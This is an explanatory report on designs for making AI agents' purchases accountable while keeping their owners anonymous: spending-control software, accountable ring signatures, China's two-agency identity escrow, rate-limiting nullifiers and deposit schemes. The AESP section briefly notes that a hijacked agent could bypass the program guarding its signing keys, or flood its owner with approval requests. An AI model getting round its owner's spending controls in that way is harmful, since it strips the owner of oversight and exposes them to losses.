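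In BAID, users can prove that they passed an identity check without giving their names. They then create a public record that lists all their agents. Anyone who deals with one of the investment firm's agents could look up the others, and if a single seller learned that the record belonged to the firm, the firm would lose its anonymity in all its agents' dealings.

Chan and colleagues want agent identifiers to connect an agent's activity across services, which an ordinary login token can't do. This would help investigators notice that one agent had harmed several victims, or trace a group of sub-agents to the agent that created them. Chan and colleagues also warn that if records of these identifiers leaked, attackers could learn which services a valuable target uses and plant malicious instructions there.

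Spending limits create a similar problem. A seller can check that an order is below $50, but can't know whether the agent has already spent $50 elsewhere that day. Someone has to add up the purchases, and whoever does so can link them. TIVA uses a public smart contract for this. A trusted intermediary like the one Chan and colleagues describe could do it privately, but would then hold the principal's whole purchase history.

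### How AESP tries to keep payments apart

In AESP, Wang aims to let the agent's owner see and control every payment without letting outsiders link the payments to each other.

A program between the agent and its signing keys controls the agent's payments. Before signing a payment, the program checks the amount, the time of day, the payee, the ledger and the type of transaction. It also checks whether the payment is the agent's first under the policy, how much money would remain, and whether the payment fits the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. If a payment fails a check, the owner's phone receives a request that expires after 30 minutes. Raising a budget requires a fingerprint or face scan, and the owner can freeze the agent at any time.

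These controls work only if the agent can't reach the keys by another route. Wang states this assumption and accepts that the guarantee is void if a hijacked agent bypasses the program. An attacker could also send the owner so many requests that the owner starts approving them carelessly, the problem NIST warned about. AESP doesn't yet limit the number of requests.

For privacy, the software can create a new address for each transaction. It derives the address from the owner's master secret and a label containing the agent's identifier, the direction of the payment, a sequence number and a transaction number. Without the secret, nobody can tell from two addresses that they have the same owner. The owner keeps an encrypted note about each address and can use these notes to reconstruct the full transaction history for an audit.

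However, the payments are on transparent ledgers, so moving the money can reveal what the addresses hide. About every four hours, the software collects the money left at these addresses into the owner's main wallet, or vault, and each transfer publicly links an address to the vault. The software varies the timing by up to 30%, shuffles the addresses and processes them in batches of five, but Wang acknowledges that this doesn't remove the link.

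An agent that mostly buys things has this problem even earlier. A new address is empty, and if the agent funds it from the vault, that transfer publicly links the address to the vault before the first purchase. AESP's privacy therefore suits an agent that receives payments and doesn't move them, unlike the agents in these examples.

Wang also claims protection only against people who read the ledger. Every seller who asks for the agent's certificate receives the same public key, which belongs to the owner, so two sellers can match their files despite the one-time addresses.

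Wang has shown that the software exists and passes 208 tests of its parts. These check, for example, that each spending rule works and that the program creates addresses correctly. They don't measure how well the system resists an attacker or an observer. Wang has planned experiments to measure this but hasn't yet reported results.

One of the planned experiments for AESP would be easy to pass. It would send AESP 1,000 unauthorised requests and 500 legitimate ones. AESP succeeds if it blocks at least 90% of the unauthorised requests and stops or queries at most 5% of the legitimate ones. But about 950 of the unauthorised requests break one of AESP's own rules, so simply applying those rules correctly would block 95%. The other 50 or so are a more interesting test, because they obey every rule but add up to something the owner didn't want.

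The planned privacy experiment seems more informative. Wang intends to generate 1,000 transactions, test how many a program can group by owner, and report separate results for addresses that have already sent money to the vault.

### Credentials and Monero payments

None of the systems described here ties an agent's credential to a Monero payment. ERC-8004, TIVA and BAID rely on smart contracts, which Monero doesn't have. AESP can sign transactions for Bitcoin, Solana, Ethereum and Ethereum-compatible networks, but not Monero. AP2's mandates stay off the ledger, but Acharya doesn't describe using them with Monero.

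A hosting company could still ask for a credential when an order is paid for in Monero. Only the company's files would link the credential to the payment, so an investigator would have to trust those files to match payments to orders.

The missing link to the payment might not matter much for the attack on the shop. The investigator wants to know who rented the server and can learn that from the signed order, without the payment. The link would matter more in a dispute about the money itself, for example if the firm said it had paid and the hosting company denied it. The firm could then use one of Monero's payment proofs, which work without a credential.

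## Anonymous signatures that an appointed party can open

A signed order lets an investigator find out who rented a server. It also lets sellers recognise a customer they share, because the agent uses the same key for every order. With a group signature, the agent instead signs as an unnamed member of a group. Sellers can't tell which member signed or whether two orders came from the same one, but an appointed party, the opener, can still identify the signer. The scheme must include an opener from the start, because each signature has to contain the signer's identity in encrypted form, and nobody can add that afterwards.

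David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. A group manager decides who belongs to the group and can use a secret key to identify the signer of any message. Ring signatures, such as Monero's, have no manager. *Compact Accountable Ring Signatures in the Plain Model* credits Xu and Yung with describing the first scheme that combines the two, in 2004. In an accountable ring signature, the signer chooses the group but must sign in a way that lets an opener identify them.

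### Signing and opening an order, step by step

Xu and Yung relied on tamper-resistant smart cards to make sure that every signature contained a trace of its signer. In 2015, Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues, in *Short Accountable Ring Signatures Based on DDH*, replaced the cards with a mathematical proof. If the market-research firm's agent used such a signature to order a server, the process would go like this:

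1. The opener picks a private key y and publishes the matching public key, Y = y · G.
2. The agent's software lists 1,000 public keys, its own and those of 999 other agents.
3. It encrypts its own public key, P, so that only the opener can read it.
4. It produces a proof that it knows the private key for one of the 1,000 public keys, and that the encrypted key is that same one.
5. It sends the hosting company the order, the list, the encrypted key, the proof and the name of the opener.
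6. The hosting company checks the proof and decides whether it trusts this opener. If it doesn't, it refuses the order.
7. If a court later orders an opening, the opener decrypts P and hands it over with another proof, which shows that the decryption is correct.

A standard way to do the encryption in step 3 appears in *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (2025), a design that lets a supervision centre identify the authors of otherwise anonymous reports. The signer picks a random number r and computes two points:

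C₁ = r · G

C₂ = P + r · Y

The term r · Y disguises P. The opener can remove it because y · C₁ gives the same point. Suppose the agent's private key is 11, the opener's is 4 and r is 6. The agent sends 6 · G and 35 · G, where 35 · G = 11 · G + 24 · G. The opener multiplies 6 · G by 4, subtracts the result from 35 · G and gets 11 · G, the agent's public key.

Without the proof in step 4, a dishonest agent could encrypt a stranger's key, and the opener would then accuse the stranger. The proof prevents this by showing that, for some key on the list, the agent knows the private key and subtracting the public key from C₂ leaves exactly r · Y, with the same r as in C₁. One way to hide which key this is, similar to Monero's ring signature, is to compute a real answer for that key and use made-up values for the other 999.

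Bootle and colleagues use a more compact proof, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible signers. A signature for 1,024 possible signers is about two and a half times as long as one for 16, although there are 64 times as many possible signers.

### What an opener can and can't do

Bootle and colleagues define the security of such a scheme through four main requirements:

- Without the opener's key, nobody can tell which of two members signed, even if they know both members' private keys and have seen the opener open other signatures.
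- The opener can't frame an innocent member, even with the help of everyone else on the list.
- The opener can always identify the signer of a valid signature and prove it.
- No signature can open to two different members, even if all the members and the opener conspire.

The first requirement solves the investment firm's problem with its two satellite companies. If the companies compared their orders, they couldn't tell that the same agent had signed both, because linking the orders would break the agent's anonymity. The requirement also protects old orders from someone who later steals the agent's key. Monero doesn't protect old payments this way, because a thief with a coin's private key can compute the coin's key image and find the payment that spent it.

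The opener doesn't receive a copy of each order, so it doesn't automatically build up a purchase history. But the four requirements don't stop it from opening any signature it obtains. In *PLATRS*, a design for ledgers whose members have all registered, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to limit this with a smart contract that accepts a request for an opening only when two signatures for the same authorisation conflict, and publicly records the request and the result. They acknowledge that the authority still has the key and can decrypt anything. If it opened a signature privately, the ledger would have no record of the opening.

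Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. With 1,024 possible signers, PLATRS takes about 10 milliseconds to sign, 4 to check a signature and half a millisecond to open one. It is also designed to resist quantum computers. Its signatures are 107 kilobytes, which is a lot for a payment of a few cents but acceptable for a server order. Signers also get a private value they can later use to prove that they signed, so an honest deployer could come forward without involving the opener.

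### Why nobody can open a Monero signature

A Monero signature contains nothing encrypted to an opener, and no master key turns key images back into public keys.

Even if Monero's users agreed to add an opener, that alone wouldn't identify the person behind a payment, because an opening produces only a public key. In PLATRS, a certificate authority has already tied every key to a registered organisation. Zhang and colleagues say that their kind of opening would not suffice on a ledger that anyone can join. On Monero, an opener would find a coin's one-time key, which isn't registered to anyone.

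An agent can still pay in Monero and sign its order with an accountable ring signature, but only the hosting company's files would link the payment to the signature, as with other credentials. On ledgers with smart contracts, the signature could also authorize the payment itself. *An Anonymous yet Accountable Contract Wallet System using Account Abstraction* (2023) proposes a wallet that uses accountable ring signatures, so that neither its users nor the opener can produce a valid but untraceable signature.

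### Identity escrow and shared keys

An opened key can be linked to a legal name only if someone keeps a register of who owns which key. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) traces the general idea, identity escrow, to a 1998 paper by Kilian and Petrank. In identity escrow, a third party holds the means to reveal an identity and may use it only under set conditions.

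The party that opens signatures doesn't have to keep the register. As *Isogeny-based Group Signatures and Accountable Ring Signatures in QROM* (2021) points out, an opener doesn't need to take part in creating the members' keys. A bank could verify firms and keep the register, while a court office opened signatures. The bank wouldn't know which key had signed an order, and the court office would need the bank's register to learn whose key it was.

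Dividing the key among several openers is another way to limit them. Xu and Yung's original scheme required several openers to decrypt together, a technique called threshold decryption. In its simplest version, the private key is the starting height of a straight line. If the key is 4 and the slope is 3, the line reaches 7, 10 and 13 at the first three steps, and each of three openers receives one of these numbers. Any two of the numbers determine the line and therefore the key. With real keys, which use arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number, one share alone reveals nothing about the key.

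The openers can open a signature together without assembling the key. For the order in the earlier example, C₁ is 6 · G. The holder of 7 computes 42 · G and the holder of 10 computes 60 · G. Twice the first result minus the second is 24 · G, and subtracting that from C₂ (35 · G) again gives 11 · G, the agent's public key. If one opener is corrupt, the other two can refuse to help, and if one loses its share, the other two can still open signatures.

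Another safeguard prevents the opener from identifying signers at will. PLATRS describes a scheme by Libert, Mouhartem and Nguyen in which the opener can identify who signed a message only after a second authority releases a token for that message. A court could act as the second authority.

### China's two-agency system

China has built an identity-escrow system for AI agents that splits the information between two government bodies instead of splitting a key. The main public account is a July 2026 paper by He and colleagues. The first author is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns part of the venture that operates it. The co-authors work for participating government bodies. The paper discusses the system's weaknesses at length but reports no measurements from its use, and outsiders can't inspect the system.

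The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who people are. The State Information Center (SIC), which belongs to the state planning agency, knows which agents belong together. A person binds an agent to their identity in these steps:

1. The person opens SIC's app, which sends them to the ministry's online identity service.
2. The service verifies them, partly with a live face scan, and gives SIC a reference number and a confirmation that the person is real. It doesn't give SIC the name.
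3. SIC issues the person a digital identifier.
4. The person installs SIC's connector, a piece of software that runs alongside the agent on their own computer or cloud account, and links it to the identifier.
5. The agent generates a key pair. SIC registers the public key and issues a credential that ties it to the person's identifier.
6. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers .cn domain names, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

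Each person has their face scanned once and can then link more agents by registering a key for each one. The ministry always gives SIC the same reference number for a person but gives other organisations different ones, so they can't combine their records by matching numbers. For companies, a government register of organisations takes the ministry's place. He and colleagues concentrate on individuals because company registrations are mostly public.

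| Who | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The name behind each reference number | Which agents the person has |
| SIC | The agents behind each reference number | The person's name |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address and public key | Whose agent it is |
| A seller | The agent's identifier and what it ordered | The name, the reference number and the person's other agents |

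### A credential for every call

When an agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it uses its credential to generate a new proof for each call. The proof shows that a verified person is behind the agent without revealing who, and the service keeps it as a record. The agent can also sign its messages, which gives the service evidence of what the agent requested. Because the service checks the credential on every call, SIC can cut off an agent, or all of one person's agents, from the next call onwards.

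This protects the principal's name but gives less privacy than an accountable ring signature. Each agent has one public identifier that every service sees, so the two satellite companies could compare records and discover they had the same customer. The investment firm could reduce the problem by linking a separate agent for each supplier, since services don't see which agents have the same owner. An agent's actions may still reveal its owner, as in the example He and colleagues give of an agent that trades one firm's inventory.

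SIC can see which agents belong to the same person. If it obtained the services' records, it could assemble a profile of everything those agents had done, and would then need only the ministry's answer to identify the person. Giving each agent a different reference number would prevent this, but He and colleagues say it would complicate tracing and make it harder to cut off all of a person's agents at once.

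An agent can also start sub-agents, which use the same connector and key. A signature doesn't show whether the parent or one of its sub-agents made it. This matters little for identifying the principal, because the parent and its sub-agents all have the same one. It matters more if the principal says that an intruder hijacked one sub-agent, because the signature can't show whether that sub-agent placed the order.

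Current Chinese law does not require people to bind their agents to their identity. Services may also accept calls without a credential. He et al. expect the pressure to enrol to grow as more services require one.

### How a trace works

A legal authority that wants to identify an agent's principal first orders SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to reveal the name that belongs to the number. Only the legal authority ever has both pieces of information.

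He and colleagues stress that this isn't a threshold scheme, since the two agencies don't have to cooperate to decrypt anything. Only laws and procedures stop either agency from answering an improper request. Each agency can log its own step, but currently no one, including any oversight body, can match the logs to see which agents were traced to which people. The system also doesn't tell the person about the trace.

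Victims can't start a trace themselves. A shop owner who has lost a weekend's sales has to persuade an authority to act, and it may refuse if it considers the loss too small. The argument for this restriction is that any shortcut for victims could also be used by the companies that the system is meant to protect people from.

### Has the system launched?

He and his colleagues wrote that the system was complete, in internal testing, and due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. There appears to be no public report that it opened by the end of September or in the two months since. It may have opened without an announcement, but the figures they promised to publish afterwards, such as the number of agents bound and traces made, don't seem to have appeared either.

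Several other Chinese agent-identity schemes started in 2026, and readers could easily mistake one of them for this system. In June, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on new national standards for connecting agents. Organisers issued the first 2,000 or so identity codes under these standards at a promotional event in July, according to the Chinese business-news report *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (每经网, 2026). The standards are guidance, and a November commentary, *碳硅道统｜智能体身份确权* (中华网, 2026), notes that China still has no unified mandatory standard for agent identity.

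In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that gives agents what they call digital passports. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes a platform built on domain names, certificates and a tamper-proof log of registrations. It mentions neither the ministry nor a division of knowledge between two agencies, though CNNIC's involvement makes the confusion especially likely. 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that a state research academy also opened its own agent-identity network to the public.

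### Who should hold the power to open?

The opener has to be someone the principal doesn't need to hide from but whom a court can compel. Bootle and colleagues suggest that an online forum could be the opener for its own users' posts, which works if users want anonymity only from each other. The same arrangement wouldn't help the investment firm, because a satellite company acting as opener could identify its customer at any time. A friend of the deployer would be an equally bad opener from the victim's point of view.

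He and colleagues compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can reveal the name | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | The user | No authority can reveal the name without the user | A guilty user can refuse |
| State-held, as in China | A legal authority that compels both agencies | Works without the user's cooperation, and no company learns the name | The state can misuse it |
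| Threshold | A minimum number of key holders acting together | Mathematics prevents a trace by too few holders | Keys are hard to manage, and absent holders can block a legitimate trace |

Their example of user control is the European Union's digital identity wallet, which lets users choose what to disclose each time. This has the same weakness as a Monero view key, since the deployer who ordered the attack will disclose nothing. He and colleagues add that the wallet is less private than the law behind it intends. Its current formats show the same signature from the issuer every time, so an issuer that colluded with a shop could recognise the credential and track the user.

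He and colleagues favour a state-held system when the principal has more to fear from companies than from the state, because it keeps names away from every company, but they favour user control when the state is the greater danger. They add that nobody should deploy a state-held system where courts can't be shown to constrain the authority that does the tracing.

The most serious objection to China's system is that one state can compel both agencies. He and colleagues concede this, and also that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better. They chose the two-agency split because the ministry's identity service already gave other organisations reference numbers instead of names, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding that service. They also argue that the state would in practice appoint the holders of a threshold key, so the same government could pressure all of them. This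 is a fair point if all the holders are in one country. Holders in several countries would be harder to pressure, but every legitimate trace would then need foreign cooperation.

They also reply that the split makes abuse visible, because an official has to approach two agencies and leaves a record at each. This reply is less convincing, because by their own account nobody can match the two records, and the holders of a threshold key could keep records too. The split does protect people against a thief or a corrupt employee at one agency, who would find only the names or only the agents. This also answers part of an argument by Abelson and other security researchers, who warned in 1997 and 2015 that systems built to give governments access create a single valuable target for attackers. Those researchers also warned that such systems set a precedent for more, and He and colleagues accept that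 no technical design can answer that.

Another objection is that the uses of tracing will expand, perhaps from serious crime to minor offences, civil disputes or routine surveillance. He and colleagues reply that this needs political safeguards: an independent oversight body with real powers, regular reviews with expiry dates, and published statistics on traces. They describe these as needed reforms, not existing features of the system. The power to cut off all of a person's agents raises the same concern. SIC is supposed to use it only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but He and colleagues say it isn't settled which agencies qualify or how someone could appeal.

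The third objection is that a trace may lead to a straw principal, a person whom the real deployer has paid, pressured or impersonated. The ministry would correctly name whoever passed the face scan, but that person only has to pass it once and could then link any number of agents for someone else. 中华网 says people may rent out or resell agent identities in bulk, and He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems. They reply that a trace still reaches a definite person, and ordinary investigators can work from there. A straw principal may be able to say who paid them, which is more than an investigator gets from a Monero ring. But if the payment came anonymously over the internet, the trail could end with someone who has no money and knows nothing useful.

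He and colleagues argue that some form of tracing is unavoidable, because agents that nobody can ever trace would have immunity, and because regulators everywhere already require tracing for remote financial services. This will not persuade those who reject every opener on principle, since they dispute that regulators are right. He and colleagues also do not claim that China passes their test, which requires someone to show that courts constrain the tracing authority before a state-held system is deployed. They offer no such evidence for China and say that the question needs a separate legal analysis.

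### The rented server, with an opener

Suppose the hosting company accepts orders only from enrolled agents, and the agent signed its order with an accountable ring signature before paying in Monero. A bank keeps the register of keys, and a court office is appointed to open signatures.

The hosting company gives the shop's investigator the signed order, which could have come from any of 1,000 agents. The investigator asks a court to open the signature and presents the shop's logs, which show the server's internet address, and the hosting company's record that this order paid for that server. If the court agrees, its office decrypts the signer's public key and proves that it did so correctly. The bank then looks up the key and names the market-research firm.

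The investigator can check the opener's proof without trusting the court office, and the proof also clears the other 999 agents. It is far better evidence than a guess about which of 16 coins paid for the server. The firm's other orders stay anonymous unless a court has those opened too.

In the Chinese system, the hosting company would have the agent's identifier instead of a list of 1,000 possible signers. If the principal were an individual, a legal authority would get the reference number from SIC and then the name from the ministry. If the shop were in Germany, the tracing might not reach that stage, because no agreement between countries covers agent identities yet. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, dividing the agent economy between the two groups.

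As with any signed order, neither system shows that the firm ordered the attack. He et al. acknowledge that attributing harm an agent does outside its signed calls requires ordinary evidence.

### The rented server, with an agent that never enrolled

The opener cannot help if the agent never enrolled and the hosting company sold to it anyway. There is no signature to open and no register entry, so the investigator has to go back to tracing the payment.

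A hosting company that requires a signature must also check that every key on the list is in the register, and accept only openers it already trusts. Otherwise, a deployer could generate 1,000 new keys, use them as the list, and sign correctly with one of them. The opener would later decrypt the signing key and prove that it was the one used, but the bank would have no name for it. The deployer could also invent an opener by generating another key pair.

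If the hosting company does both, an agent that hasn't enrolled can't rent from it, but the deployer can try others until one accepts an unsigned order.

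## Penalties and proofs that need no name

Some designs hold anonymous users to a rule without giving anyone the power to unmask them. In the oldest, payers stay anonymous as long as they follow the rule, and breaking it produces evidence that identifies them. Later designs take a deposit from each user, so a seller can penalise a customer whose name nobody knows. These designs may suit people who object on principle to anyone having the power to unmask users.

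### Cash that exposes a double spender

*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) describes digital coins for shops that can't contact the bank at every sale. Such a shop can't tell whether a customer has already spent a copy of the same coin elsewhere. Monero's network rejects the second spend, whereas the 1990 design allows it but lets the bank identify the customer afterwards.

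Alice has an account at the bank, which knows who she is. She withdraws and spends a coin like this:

1. Her software splits her account number into two pieces, each of which looks random on its own. It does this many times, with new random pieces each time, and seals every pair.
2. The bank picks half of the pairs at random and has Alice open them, to check that they contain her account number.
3. The bank signs the other pairs without seeing what is in them. These pairs are the coin, and the signing method disguises it so that the bank can't recognise it later.
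4. When Alice pays, the shop chooses at random which piece of each pair she must reveal.
5. The shop sends the coin and the revealed pieces to the bank, which credits its account.

If Alice spends the coin again, the second shop makes its own random choices and will almost certainly ask for the other piece of at least one pair. Suppose her account number is 1011 in binary and one piece is 0110. The other piece is 1101, which has a 1 wherever 1011 and 0110 differ. The bank compares the two pieces in the same way and gets 1011. If a coin has 20 pairs, the chance that two shops make identical choices is about one in a million.

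If Alice spends a coin only once, no amount of computing power can link it to her account. In the basic version, the bank could frame her for double spending, because it knows her account number and could invent matching pieces. Chaum and colleagues admit that the bank's evidence would therefore have no legal significance. In their improved version, Alice signs a statement about some hidden values when she withdraws the coin. To prove a double spend, the bank must produce more of those values than she showed it during the withdrawal.

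As Finney points out in *Detecting Double Spending*, the name still comes from a bank that checked Alice's identity. But the bank has no key that reveals the identity in an honestly spent coin, so it couldn't list her purchases even if a court ordered it to.

### Signatures that expose a second signature

Fujisaki and Suzuki's *Traceable Ring Signature* applies the idea to ring signatures, without a bank or a group manager. Each signature has a tag made up of a topic and the list of possible signers. Suppose a hosting company offers one free trial per agent in December, and an agent signs its order as one of 1,000 listed agents. If the agent signs a different order under the same tag, anyone can compute the agent's public key from the two signatures. If it signs the same order twice, observers learn only that the same agent made both signatures. Signatures with different tags remain unlinkable,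 and the other 999 agents can't frame an honest agent even if they all conspire.

Monero's key image also reveals that two signatures came from the same key, but not which key. Liu (2025) argues in *Traceability for Free* that tracing, which identifies the key, is more useful because a cheat almost always signs two different messages, such as two conflicting payments. Even so, researchers and developers have given traceable signatures far less attention than linkable ones such as Monero's. One drawback was that tracing took longer as the ring grew. Liu's design removes this delay, and a signature for a ring of 1,024 possible signers is 1,184 bytes, about the same size as the best comparable linkable signatures.

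Tracing would add little to Monero itself, because it would expose only an unregistered one-time key.

### Two points on a secret line

A rate-limiting nullifier (RLN) lets an anonymous user do something a limited number of times, such as send ten messages a day. According to *Semaphore RLN, rate limiting nullifier*, the forum post that proposed it, an earlier system could set such a limit but couldn't punish members who broke it, because nothing linked a message to its sender. With an RLN, the messages of a sender who breaks the limit reveal a secret that gives others access to the sender's deposit.

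The project's documentation, Rate-Limiting Nullifier's *Technical side of RLN*, describes how this works. To join, a user picks a secret number a₀, publishes its hash and pays a deposit into a smart contract. Each permitted message has its own slot. For each slot, the user's software computes a line:

A(x) = a₁ · x + a₀

The slope a₁ is a hash of the secret, the application and time period, and the slot number, so every slot has a different line. The software hashes the message to get x, then publishes x and A(x) with the message. It also publishes a hash of a₁, called the nullifier, which is the same for any two messages in one slot. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the user has registered, that the point is on the correct line, and that the slot number is within the limit.

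Suppose the secret is 9 and the slope for the first slot is 4. If the message hashes to 2, the user publishes the point (2, 17). Many lines pass through this point, so it doesn't reveal the secret. If the user sends another message in the same slot and it hashes to 5, the second point is (5, 29). Anyone can now calculate the slope, (29 − 17) / (5 − 2) = 4, and the secret, 17 − 2 · 4 = 9. They can use the secret to take the deposit and remove the user from the group.

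Points from different slots don't combine this way. If the next slot has a slope of 6, a message that hashes to 3 gives the point (3, 27). The line through (2, 17) and (3, 27) starts at −3, which isn't the secret.

A security audit by Electisec (2023) found that the penalty doesn't grow with the amount of spam. Two messages in one slot forfeit the whole deposit, so a user who has already sent two loses nothing more by sending a thousand before being removed. A member can also lose the deposit by accident. Gürel, Şen and Yayla (2026) explain in *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* that the standard design uses a single key for a member's identity, authority and punishment. If a firm ran two copies of an agent with the same key and both used slot 5, it could lose its deposit.

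The rule can rely on reputation instead of money. Status Network allows new users 6 free transactions a day and those with the best reputations more than 432,000. Its 128 highest-ranked users watch for breaches. Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design in which users can't sell or transfer their reputation. A newcomer has little reputation to lose, but can't do much damage with six transactions a day.

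### Anonymous credits for AI services

Davide Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin applied RLNs to online services in a 2026 proposal, *ZK API Usage Credits*. A user makes one deposit and then sends many requests, for example to an AI model, without the provider learning who sent them or which ones came from the same user.

Each request uses a ticket, numbered from 0. The user's software proves that the user can afford ticket i by showing that:

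(i + 1) · C ≤ D + R

C is the maximum price of a request, D is the deposit and R is the total of the refunds so far. Suppose a user deposits $100 and the maximum price is 50 cents. Without refunds, the deposit pays for 200 requests. If each request costs only 20 cents and the provider refunds the other 30, it pays for 498 requests.

Using one ticket for two different requests reveals the user's secret, and anyone who finds it can claim the deposit. This penalty doesn't cover a user who pays correctly but asks the model for instructions to build a weapon. The user therefore also puts down a policy stake, which the provider can have burned (destroyed) but can't keep, so it can't profit directly from a false accusation. The ledger records every burn, along with any evidence that the provider posts, so outsiders can monitor how often the provider burns stakes.

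It isn't clear how the contract would find the right stake to burn. The provider gives it the nullifier of the offending request, which doesn't show whose deposit paid for that request. A working version would need another step to link the nullifier to the deposit without identifying the user.

Replies on the forum raised other problems. A former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face warned that the provider could use the length and timing of requests to group them by customer, even if the payments could not be linked. Another commenter pointed out that users could claim their own deposits after receiving a service but before the provider had collected its payment, and suggested holding forfeited money for a while in case of disputes. A third argued that money-laundering rules would require providers to identify their customers anyway.

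Another reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* noted that the deposit is a public transaction, often from an address whose owner is known to an exchange. That wouldn't show which requests the user made. But if the user reused a ticket, anyone could hash the exposed secret, find the matching registration, and trace it to the address that paid the deposit. A user who breaks the rule could therefore lose their anonymity as well as their money.

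### One budget for many sellers

An agent that uses ten providers would generally need ten deposits of this kind. In *PrivateX402*, McMenamin and Grigor propose a single payment channel that covers all the providers. The customer opens it with one transaction on the ledger, pays the providers with signed receipts off the ledger, and settles with all of them at the end.

Suppose the investment firm puts $100 into a channel and budgets $60 for one satellite company and $40 for another. It must also put down $50 as collateral. The ledger shows the total, but not the companies or their budgets. With each purchase, the firm sends the seller a receipt for everything it has spent with that seller so far.

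If the firm owes the first company $55 but declares only $10 when it closes the channel, the company has a day to submit its latest receipt. The contract then burns the $50 of collateral, pays the company $55 and lets the other company claim its full $40 budget. The firm could expect to profit from cheating only if the first company missed the deadline more than half the time. The dispute also publicly links the first company to the firm's address. McMenamin and Grigor accept this loss of privacy because it happens only when the customer has cheated.

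| | Usage credits | PrivateX402 |
|---|---|---|
| What a seller can't see | Who the customer is, and which requests share a customer | The customer's other sellers and their budgets |
| What the public can't see | Which deposit paid for which request | Which sellers the customer uses, and what each one gets |
| What the public can see | Each deposit and the address that made it | The channel's total and when it settles, and each seller's total claims per period |
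| What triggers a penalty | Reusing a ticket, or breaking the provider's policy | Understating what the customer owes |
| What the customer loses | The deposit, or the policy stake | Collateral worth half the budget |

With the usage-credit design, a satellite company cannot link the investment firm's purchases to one another, even by studying its own records. With PrivateX402, each satellite company can see all of the firm's dealings with it, but not the firm's dealings with its rival. PrivateX402 has a working prototype, but the secure hardware that would check the sums is still a mock-up.

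These two designs penalise customers, whereas *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* protects them from sellers who don't deliver. A contract holds the payment until the seller proves that it ran a particular AI model on the customer's input. If no valid proof arrives by the deadline, the customer can take the money back without knowing who the seller is. On a test network this cost about 1.8 cents per request. The design is practical only for models with up to a few tens of millions of parameters, which are far smaller than the ones that power agents.

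### Proving that money comes from an approved set

Privacy Pools, a system on Ethereum, lets honest users show that their money did not come from known thefts. Buterin, Illum and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance* after thieves' use of Tornado Cash, an earlier pool, cast suspicion on its other users.

A user deposits money into a pool from a visible address and later withdraws it to a new one. The withdrawal includes a zero-knowledge proof that the money came from one of the pool's deposits, and that the same deposit is in a smaller list called the association set. The proof doesn't show which deposit it was.

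In the paper's example, Alice, Bob, Carl, David and Eve each make a deposit, and everyone knows that Eve's money is stolen. The other four choose an association set that leaves out her deposit. Eve can't leave out her own deposit and wants the largest set she can get, so she uses all five. Everyone can then tell, without decrypting anything, that the withdrawal with the larger set is hers, but they can't tell which of the other four made each remaining withdrawal.

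Buterin and colleagues want users to choose their own sets of deposits, usually by subscribing to a provider that compiles them. One provider might accept every deposit after a week unless it was linked to a theft or a sanctioned address. Another might accept a small sum from each verified person every month. A group of banks could list only their own customers' deposits. Buterin and colleagues oppose giving one authority control over who may use a pool, since somebody would have to decide who held that power.

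In practice one company, 0xbow, chooses the set. The Block's *0xbow unveils ‘Privacy Pools,’ a new blockchain privacy tool* reported the launch, and L2BEAT's *Privacy Pools* describes a system holding $9.38 million in which only deposits that 0xbow approves can be withdrawn privately. 0xbow can revoke its approval later, because each private withdrawal has to match the latest list. Depositors can always withdraw to the original address, but that withdrawal is public. On 11 March 2026, 0xbow posted a list that matched no deposits, which blocked all private withdrawals for two hours. Deposits in one stablecoin stayed off the list for 13 days.

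According to L2BEAT, 0xbow could also publish a list containing a single deposit, so that any withdrawal using the list would reveal its source. 0xbow therefore has considerable power over future withdrawals, though it can't open past ones as an opener could.

If a withdrawal from the pool paid for a crime, the other depositors could also help investigators by each proving that it wasn't theirs, until only the culprit remained. They would need to have kept the secret data for their deposits, and Buterin and colleagues expect some to refuse if they sympathise with the culprit.

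### Harms that a contract can't recognise

Double spending, reusing a ticket and understating a bill each produce two records that contradict each other, so a computer can detect them without understanding what happened. An attack on a shop from a rented server produces no such contradiction, and the agent that rented the server may have followed every payment rule.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* argues that precise rules have an advantage because AI agents respond less well than people to vague ones. That is a good reason to use contracts for payments, but much of the law on harm is deliberately vague. A court may have to decide whether the market-research firm took reasonable care of its server, and no contract can compute that. The policy stake covers vague rules only because the provider judges whether a customer broke them.

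The size of the deposit matters too. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat, abandon its identity and start again under a new one. Cheating pays if:

gain from cheating > future business lost + cost of starting again + deposit lost

If a new identity costs little and a good reputation is quick to rebuild, the deposit has to provide most of the deterrence. But Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger deposit makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort an honest agent puts into it.

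A deposit may have to exceed the sum at risk, because cheats don't always get caught. If only one cheat in four loses the deposit, the deposit has to be more than four times the gain from cheating. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing groups of agents, calculates that an honest agent in a $100,000 project would have to lock up about $376,000, which it would get back when it finishes. At 5% annual interest, locking up that sum for a day would cost only about $52, so the main obstacle is having $376,000 to lock up.

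### A deposit or a defendant

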